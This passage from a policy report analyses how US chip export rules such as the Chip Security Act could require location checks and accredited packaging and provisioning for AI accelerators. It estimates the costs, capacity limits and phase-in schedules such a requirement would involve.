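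A governed chip would make the dispute harder to settle, because it would contain a function that reports to someone else. The seller would have to claim that the chip has no functions beyond those disclosed, instead of claiming that it has no reporting function at all. The customer could test part of that claim by routing all the chip's messages through equipment the customer controls. A location check needs only a short reply to each challenge, so large or unexpected messages would stand out. A few secret bits could still be hidden in a signature, but the customer could limit that leak by restricting how often the chip answers.

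NVIDIA's position has also shifted. In 2025 it distinguished hardware backdoors from optional software that the user controls. In late 2026, Eastland reported, the company said it would require customers outside the United States that rent out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track processors' locations for US government audits. These customers know the software is there, but it is no longer optional for them, and foreign governments may be less willing to accept NVIDIA's earlier distinction.

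### What the Chip Security Act would cover

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that by July, sources were saying the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would include the act. Eastland reported that the act changed little on its way into the final defense package, which still had to be released and passed.

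*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June 28 version of the act proposed as an addition to the House defense bill, gives the fullest picture of what the act might require. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This could be an on-site audit at the customer's data center, a periodic statement by a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, or a software location check using landmark servers. All three apply after the chips are delivered.

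Several provisions keep the requirement away from factories and hardware. Nothing in the amendment would direct Commerce to:

- apply the mechanism requirements to a company that fabricates chips but does not design them;
- require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware;
- require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch;
- apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

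The first provision would spare TSMC when it makes NVIDIA's processors, but it might not spare a company such as Intel when it makes a chip it also designed. The amendment does not mention packaging or provisioning sites, so it is unclear whether a packaging company would count as a fabricator. The provisions limit what the act orders Commerce to do and leave the department's other export-control powers intact.

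Under the act, manufacturers would mainly have to answer requests for information. Huizenga's bill would let Commerce keep a record of exported chips, including their locations and users, and require anyone involved in their design, manufacture or distribution to supply information for it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate of the committee's version, identifies a similar duty for companies that produce, sell or transfer the chips without needing an export license. Commerce could therefore ask a packaging company for serial numbers, but the company would not have to let an assessor watch its production line. The estimate allows for the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at Commerce, which is enough to write rules and process licenses but far too few to inspect factories.

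One possible route to factory standards is a periodic review by Commerce. Two years after enactment, and annually for the next three years, the department would have to assess whether the mechanisms need improving. Where necessary, it would support research, including work on updated threat models and ways to trace materials and data through a product's life. It would also estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms on a large scale. If an assessment found copied keys or false certificates, Commerce would have a reason to set rules for provisioning sites. It could then take up to two more years to require any improvement, but it would not have to require one.

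Inspections under the act might also be easy to evade. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a data center with advance warning could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Commerce could fix this in its regulations by requiring visits at short notice. Rehman also proposes making the record of exported chips compulsory, partly because it could help to verify a future treaty. It would help with only half of that verification, because the June text exempts chips in the United States, so China would learn nothing from the record about American data centers.

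Among other recent US measures, a Commerce rule from late 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large clusters of chips, and the proposed Match Act would limit the chipmaking tools that Chinese factories can buy and have serviced. A rule from January 2025 comes closest to accreditation. It lists approved packaging companies whose statements about a chip's transistor count can help show that the chip falls below the export limits. Commerce is thus already willing to rely on selected packaging companies for transistor counts, but the rule does not rely on them for the integrity of a chip's circuits or the secrecy of its keys.

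## What accreditation would cost in money and supply

If Commerce required accredited packaging and provisioning, chip companies would have to spend money on secure production, and they might be unable to sell chips from plants that had not yet qualified. The spending would be fairly easy to absorb over a large production run. The lost output could be much more serious, because the plants that package AI chips are already full.

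### What accreditation has cost so far

There appears to be no published fee for DMEA accreditation or figure for how long it usually takes. Coleman's panel found the same lack of figures for quantifiable assurance, but it expected much of the extra work in the RAMP pilot to shrink on later designs.

The panel gives dates for one case, GlobalFoundries' 14 nm process, which met US arms export rules in 2020 and received DMEA accreditation in March 2023. That gap of two to three years is a poor measure of DMEA's speed, because the panel doesn't say when the company applied or how much of the time went into changing the plant.

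The program's past spending is also a weak guide to costs at high volume. DMEA officials told auditors that they had bought more than $400 million of one type of microcircuit from accredited suppliers between fiscal 2020 and 2024, or about $80 million a year, according to GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2025). At $30,000 per AI accelerator, the price assumed throughout these calculations, $80 million would buy fewer than 2,700 accelerators.

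### Testing the panel's cost range

The only published figures for an overlay come from Coleman's panel, which heard estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding protection for classified information to a commercial production line. The panel called the estimates "not credible without analysis and justification," and did not break them down or say whether they covered one factory or several. An overlay for governed AI chips would also protect different things, mainly parts, keys and records.

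The range can still help to test whether money alone would rule accreditation out. If an overlay costs C dollars and the company spreads this over five years at N chips a year, then

added cost per chip = C / (5 × N)

At a million chips a year, $200 million adds $40 to each chip and $5 billion adds $1,000. This raises the price of a $30,000 accelerator by 0.1% to 3.3%, which customers waiting months for chips would probably pay.

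The budget for a new packaging plant provides a rough check on the range. Amkor Technology announced in September 2026 that it would spend about $12 billion on its Arizona campus. An overlay costing $200 million would add less than 2% to that budget, which seems plausible for locked storage, cameras, separate computer networks and secure rooms. An overlay costing $5 billion would add 42%, and a company would probably have to build a second set of production lines to spend that much.

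The panel thought wafer fabrication did not need separate lines, because protecting classified information there mostly involves handling data. Packaging might need more separation. In the panel's example of a classified flow, the packaging equipment is inside a protected space. If the plant could use that equipment for only one customer's chips, some of its capacity would sit idle whenever that customer ordered less. An accreditor could avoid much of this expense by letting governed chips share a line with other products, if the plant kept their parts and records separate.

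### Costs that recur every year

In the panel's example, cleared employees oversee the handling of wafers and masks, but the foundry workers who do the handling don't need clearances. A packaging plant that copied this approach might need 200 extra people to guard storage, check custody records and supervise sensitive steps. At $200,000 each per year, they would add $40 to the cost of each chip if the plant packaged a million chips a year.

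Finding these people may be harder than paying them. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025) cites an industry estimate that more than half of the new US chip jobs expected by 2030 may go unfilled. Limiting sensitive jobs to US citizens would make the shortage worse, and a plant that could not fill its security posts might have to run fewer shifts.

Coleman's panel wanted independent assessors to work alongside the supplier instead of visiting for occasional audits. Ten resident assessors at $300,000 a year would add only $3 per chip, so there is little reason to economize on them.

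An extra check costs far more if it slows the whole line than if it only makes chips wait. Suppose every chip spends two more days in a sealed storeroom while the plant matches records. About 5,500 chips worth $164 million would be in storage at any time. If the company pays 10% a year to finance them, the delay adds about $16 per chip. If the check instead takes time on the plant's busiest machine and reduces output by 2%, the company would lose 20,000 chips a year, or $600 million in sales. Plants should therefore do as many checks as possible while parts are already waiting.

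**Destroyed samples.** Testing 2,995 chips a year, the sample size calculated earlier for finding an alteration in 0.1% of output, would destroy about $90 million worth of accelerators. At an output of one million chips a year, this adds $90 per chip, before the cost of the laboratory. At ten million chips a year, the same sample would add only $9 per chip, but 0.1% of output would be 10,000 altered chips. Catching an attacker who altered just 1,000 would require about ten times as many samples, which would bring the cost back to $90 per chip.

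Accreditation could lower yield, because extra handling can damage parts and a mistake in setting permanent fuses can ruin a finished chip. TSMC says that more than 98% of its largest current CoWoS packages work, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. If security steps caused one more package in 100 to fail, the designer would lose 10,000 packages in a million, worth $300 million. Each failure would also waste good processor dies and memory stacks. No published evidence shows how much yield an accredited packaging line loses, so an accreditor should measure the loss in a trial before setting a deadline.

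The table compares these costs for a million chips a year at $30,000 each. Only the overlay range comes from a published source, and the other amounts are illustrations.

| Cost | Assumption | Cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Plant changes | $200 million to $5 billion over five years | $40 to $1,000 |
| Security staff | 200 people at $200,000 a year | $40 |
| Resident assessors | 10 people at $300,000 a year | $3 |
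| Waiting time | Two extra days at a financing cost of 10% a year | $16 |
| Destroyed samples | 2,995 chips a year | $90 |
| Lost yield | One more failure per 100 packages | $300 |
| Slower production | 2% less output | $600 in lost sales |

Some of these may overlap, since the panel's range might already include staff or audits. But the comparison suggests that a small loss of output could cost more than guards, assessors and destroyed samples combined. A company negotiating with an accreditor therefore has more reason to worry about any check that slows production than about the number of audits.

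### Where the packaging capacity is

The Defense Department estimates that 98% of the assembly, packaging and testing of all microelectronics takes place outside the United States, along with 88% of production, GAO reported in July 2025. Most of this work is in Taiwan, South Korea and China. The estimate includes cheap chips that are easy to package. GAO's December 2025 report puts the US share of advanced packaging at about a quarter in 2020. That category is also much broader than AI accelerators, so neither figure shows how much accelerator packaging a rule could cover inside the United States.

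TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that all of TSMC's packaging capacity, including for CoWoS, the most important method, is still in Taiwan. The company has five advanced packaging and test plants there, according to DonanımHaber's *TSMC talebe yetişemiyor*, a Turkish news report.

AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) reports that TSMC plans to double its CoWoS capacity from an expected 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 in 2028. The Italian report gives the same figures, but both rely on the Taiwanese press, so they do not confirm each other. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive still described CoWoS capacity as extremely tight, according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026).

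These wafer figures allow a rough estimate of actual capacity to replace the assumed million chips. The largest CoWoS packages in mass production cover 5.5 reticles, where a reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once. Tom's Hardware puts a reticle at 858 square millimeters, so each package takes up about 4,700 square millimeters. A 300-millimeter wafer has room for 14 of these by area, but its round edge reduces the number to about ten. At 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC could make roughly 1.3 million large packages a month, or 15.6 million a year.

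This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of capacity. Smaller packages would raise the number, but some of the capacity goes to products other than AI accelerators, and TSMC expects to reach the rate of 130,000 only at the end of the year. Even so, a million chips is closer to one month of TSMC's capacity than to a year of it.

Higher volume reduces an overlay's cost per chip, but each plant might need its own overlay. If an overlay cost $200 million at each of TSMC's five plants, the $1 billion total would add about $13 to each package over five years. At $5 billion per plant, the overlays would add about $320. The cost per chip would be high at a plant that installed a full overlay for a small share of production, as a new American site might have to do.

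### New American plants

Four projects with federal funding are particularly relevant to AI chips. GAO's December 2025 report lists these awards from the CHIPS and Science Act:

| Plant | Planned packaging work | Federal award |
|---|---|---|
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | High-volume advanced packaging for AI and high-performance computing | $400 million |
| Intel, Rio Rancho, New Mexico | High-volume advanced packaging | $500 million |
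| SK hynix, West Lafayette, Indiana | Three-dimensional packaging of memory for AI | $950 million, including a $500 million loan |
| GlobalFoundries, Malta, New York | Advanced packaging for high-performance computing and national security | $495 million |

The last three awards also support some chip manufacturing. SK hynix's plant would supply memory stacks, which another plant would have to join to processors.

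Amkor's campus matters most for an accreditation rule because it is the only one of the four designed to package many companies' AI processors. Customers have already committed to more cleanroom space than the 33,000 square meters planned for the first phase. Construction of a second phase with 60,000 square meters should begin in late 2027 and finish by the end of 2029. Amkor has also announced a $1.5 billion, multi-year agreement with NVIDIA, which will pay part of the money in advance to help expand Amkor's US capacity.

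A secure area built into the first phase would take space that customers have already reserved. But NVIDIA is helping to pay for the building, so it is in a good position to ask for accreditation. Adding locked storage and separate computer networks to the second phase would be much cheaper before construction starts than after the machines are in place.

Washington has less influence over these projects now that it has committed most of the money. When Commerce chose which companies to fund, it treated participation in the Trusted Foundry program as evidence of experience in managing national security risks. It could have made accreditation a condition of funding. By July 2026 it had committed $31.7 billion of the $35.5 billion available, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). The remaining $3.8 billion would not cover one overlay at the high end of the panel's range.

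Commerce can quickly drop the conditions on an award, as it did with Intel's. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in the company and removed the remaining milestones from Intel's six projects, including New Mexico. It now considers all six complete because Intel has spent enough on eligible costs. Intel may still expand its packaging on schedule, but Commerce can no longer withhold payments if it doesn't.

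A tax credit may be more useful than the remaining grants. Companies can claim 35% of qualified investments in advanced semiconductor manufacturing facilities. If security improvements qualified, $200 million of them would cost a company $130 million after the credit. The credit would not help plants abroad, where most of the capacity is.

Commerce has also cut back its support for research on future packaging methods. In January 2025 it awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It ended one award in April 2026 before paying anything, and by July 15 officials had not decided whether to change, continue or cancel the other two. One of those two recipients had received about $11.3 million before it stopped work in February.

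GAO counted $7.8 billion in canceled chip research awards, but most of that was for a national semiconductor research center. The packaging awards would have funded research on new materials and methods, not large production lines, so their loss is unlikely to delay Amkor's Arizona plant. It could, however, make the United States more dependent on foreign suppliers for future packaging methods.

### How much output a sudden rule could block

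If a rule took effect when accredited sites had 20% of packaging capacity, designers could sell only 20% of their normal output as compliant until more sites qualified. At a million chips a year, about 17,000 of the usual 83,000 chips a month would comply. Unaccredited plants could keep packaging chips and store them, but this would help only if the rule allowed the accreditor to approve those chips afterward.

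At TSMC's estimated capacity for the end of 2026, the same 20% limit would block about a million large packages a month. The actual shortfall would probably be larger at first, because no DMEA-accredited site is known to package AI accelerators in large numbers.

Intel's packaging alone would not be enough to reach 20%. Analysts expect 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS-equivalent wafers a month from Intel in 2027, and TecnoAndroid relays an estimate of 40,000 to 45,000 for 2028. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 a month for TSMC in 2027. If DMEA accredited every Intel line, those lines would provide at most 9% of the two companies' combined capacity in 2027 and 13% to 15% in 2028. Counting other packaging companies would lower these shares. A rule could reach 20% by 2028 only if Amkor, TSMC or another large packager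 also qualified.

A plant might also have to close while it installs new storage, walls or computer systems. If all production stopped for a month, about 83,000 chips from a supply of a million a year would be delayed. Those chips would be worth $2.5 billion, more than 12 times the panel's lowest estimate for an overlay. At TSMC's 2026 capacity, a month's closure would delay roughly 1.3 million large packages. A sensible accreditor would not close every plant at once, but closing one of five equal plants for a month would still delay about 260,000 packages.

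The length of the delay depends on spare capacity. A plant that normally runs at its limit cannot catch up until it adds machines or gets more out of the ones it has. A supplier able to produce 10% more than usual would need ten months to make up for one lost month. Buying more equipment would also be slow, since Chen reports delivery times of at least seven to nine months.

A plant can stay open during most of the work of accreditation. Assessors can review procedures and interview staff while machines run, and the plant can install storage or cameras in one area at a time. A month's stoppage is therefore a severe case. The 20% limit is a more realistic danger, because a backlog of applications could cause it even if no factory lost any production.

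### Phasing in the rule

A later deadline gives more plants time to qualify. Suppose accredited sites start with 20% of capacity and another 10% qualifies every three months. If the rule applied immediately, it would block 80% of output in the first quarter, 70% in the second, and so on down to zero. The total blocked would be 3.6 quarters' output, or 900,000 chips if all plants together make a million a year.

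| When the rule takes effect | Accredited capacity at that time | Chips blocked before all capacity qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 20% | 900,000 |
| After one year | 60% | 250,000 |
| After two years | 100% | 0 |

If accredited capacity started at zero, an immediate rule would block 1,375,000 chips, and the deadline would have to be two and a half years away to avoid any loss. The most important assumption is that plants keep qualifying at a steady rate. They might not try to qualify if they expected the government to postpone the deadline, and the Defense Department's long delay with its own microelectronics standards would give them reason to expect that.

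The compliance period should therefore start when the accreditor publishes its final criteria, and companies should have intermediate deadlines. For example, a plant could have six months to submit its custody plan and a year to complete a trial batch. Provisional approval, like the nine-month certificates GSMA gives to new sites, would let a plant sell chips while assessors checked its live production.

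Accreditation could also begin with new production lines. If TSMC's plans hold, half of its capacity at the end of 2028 will have been added in the previous two years. Plants could build the security measures into these lines and qualify the lines before they run any customer orders, so accreditation would not interrupt existing work. However, chips from the older lines would stay outside the system for several years.

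Commerce could also apply the requirement first to exports to places where it considers smuggling most likely. If those places took 15% of a million chips a year, accredited plants with 20% of capacity could supply all 150,000. But smugglers could respond by buying chips elsewhere, so this would work only as a temporary step. An exception for times when accredited capacity is unavailable would be even weaker, because with every plant full, companies could claim it almost all the time.

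### Using plants in allied countries

A rule limited to American plants could not take effect until new plants were running, which can take two to five years. Accepting plants in Taiwan and South Korea would make most existing capacity eligible immediately. The main delay would then be assessing perhaps a dozen large sites, which a well-staffed accreditor might do in two years.

South Korea could be a useful place to start. Evertiq's *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026) reports that Amkor is expanding its campus in Gwangju to package more chips for AI and accelerated computing. Amkor has worked there since the 1990s, and because its headquarters are in the United States, ownership should be less of an obstacle than at a foreign company. But the site is outside the Five Eyes countries, and DMEA would need permission to accredit it. South Korean authorities would also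 have to vet the staff or help American officials do so.

Taiwan offers much more capacity but has greater political and military risks. Accrediting TSMC's plants there would not protect supply if a conflict or an earthquake closed them, but it would not increase the danger either, since customers already depend on those plants. An American-only rule would eventually reduce that dependence, but it would block most of the world's best AI chips until replacement plants opened.

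Accepting sites in allied countries seems clearly better for supply, and the added security risk is probably manageable if the same assessors inspect every plant and keep copies of the records. A government that required US clearances for everyone would lose most of the supply benefit.

### Starting with provisioning

Separate provisioning sites would be the quickest part of the system to introduce. By the earlier estimate, a million chips a year would require 21 stations, so 15.6 million would require about 325, which is still a small operation compared with a packaging plant. If two sites together cost $50 million to build and $20 million a year to run, they would cost $150 million over five years, or $30 per chip at a million chips a year.

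The packaging plants could continue operating as usual while these sites prepared. Designers would need time to change their chips and test programs so that packages could leave the plants without keys, but nobody would have to rebuild a packaging line. The sites could practice on trial batches and qualify before the rule took effect.

Provisioning would also recover from an interruption much faster than packaging. If both sites closed for a month, about 83,000 finished packages would accumulate in storage. With 50% more stations than they normally need, the sites could clear the backlog in two months after reopening. Spare stations are cheap enough to make this practical, whereas 50% spare packaging capacity would cost billions of dollars. The two sites should be far apart and each able to handle most of the work, because otherwise a fire or a failed audit at one could delay every governed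 chip.

Under this option, packaging plants could still swap dies or hide rejects, so it would preserve supply partly by accepting less protection at first. Commerce could reduce that risk by requiring every packaging plant to send its wafer maps and test logs to the designer from the start. This requires new software and some auditing, but no cleared workforce or separate production line. Commerce could then require accreditation for new packaging lines as they open in Arizona, Taiwan and South Korea, and set a later deadline for older lines.
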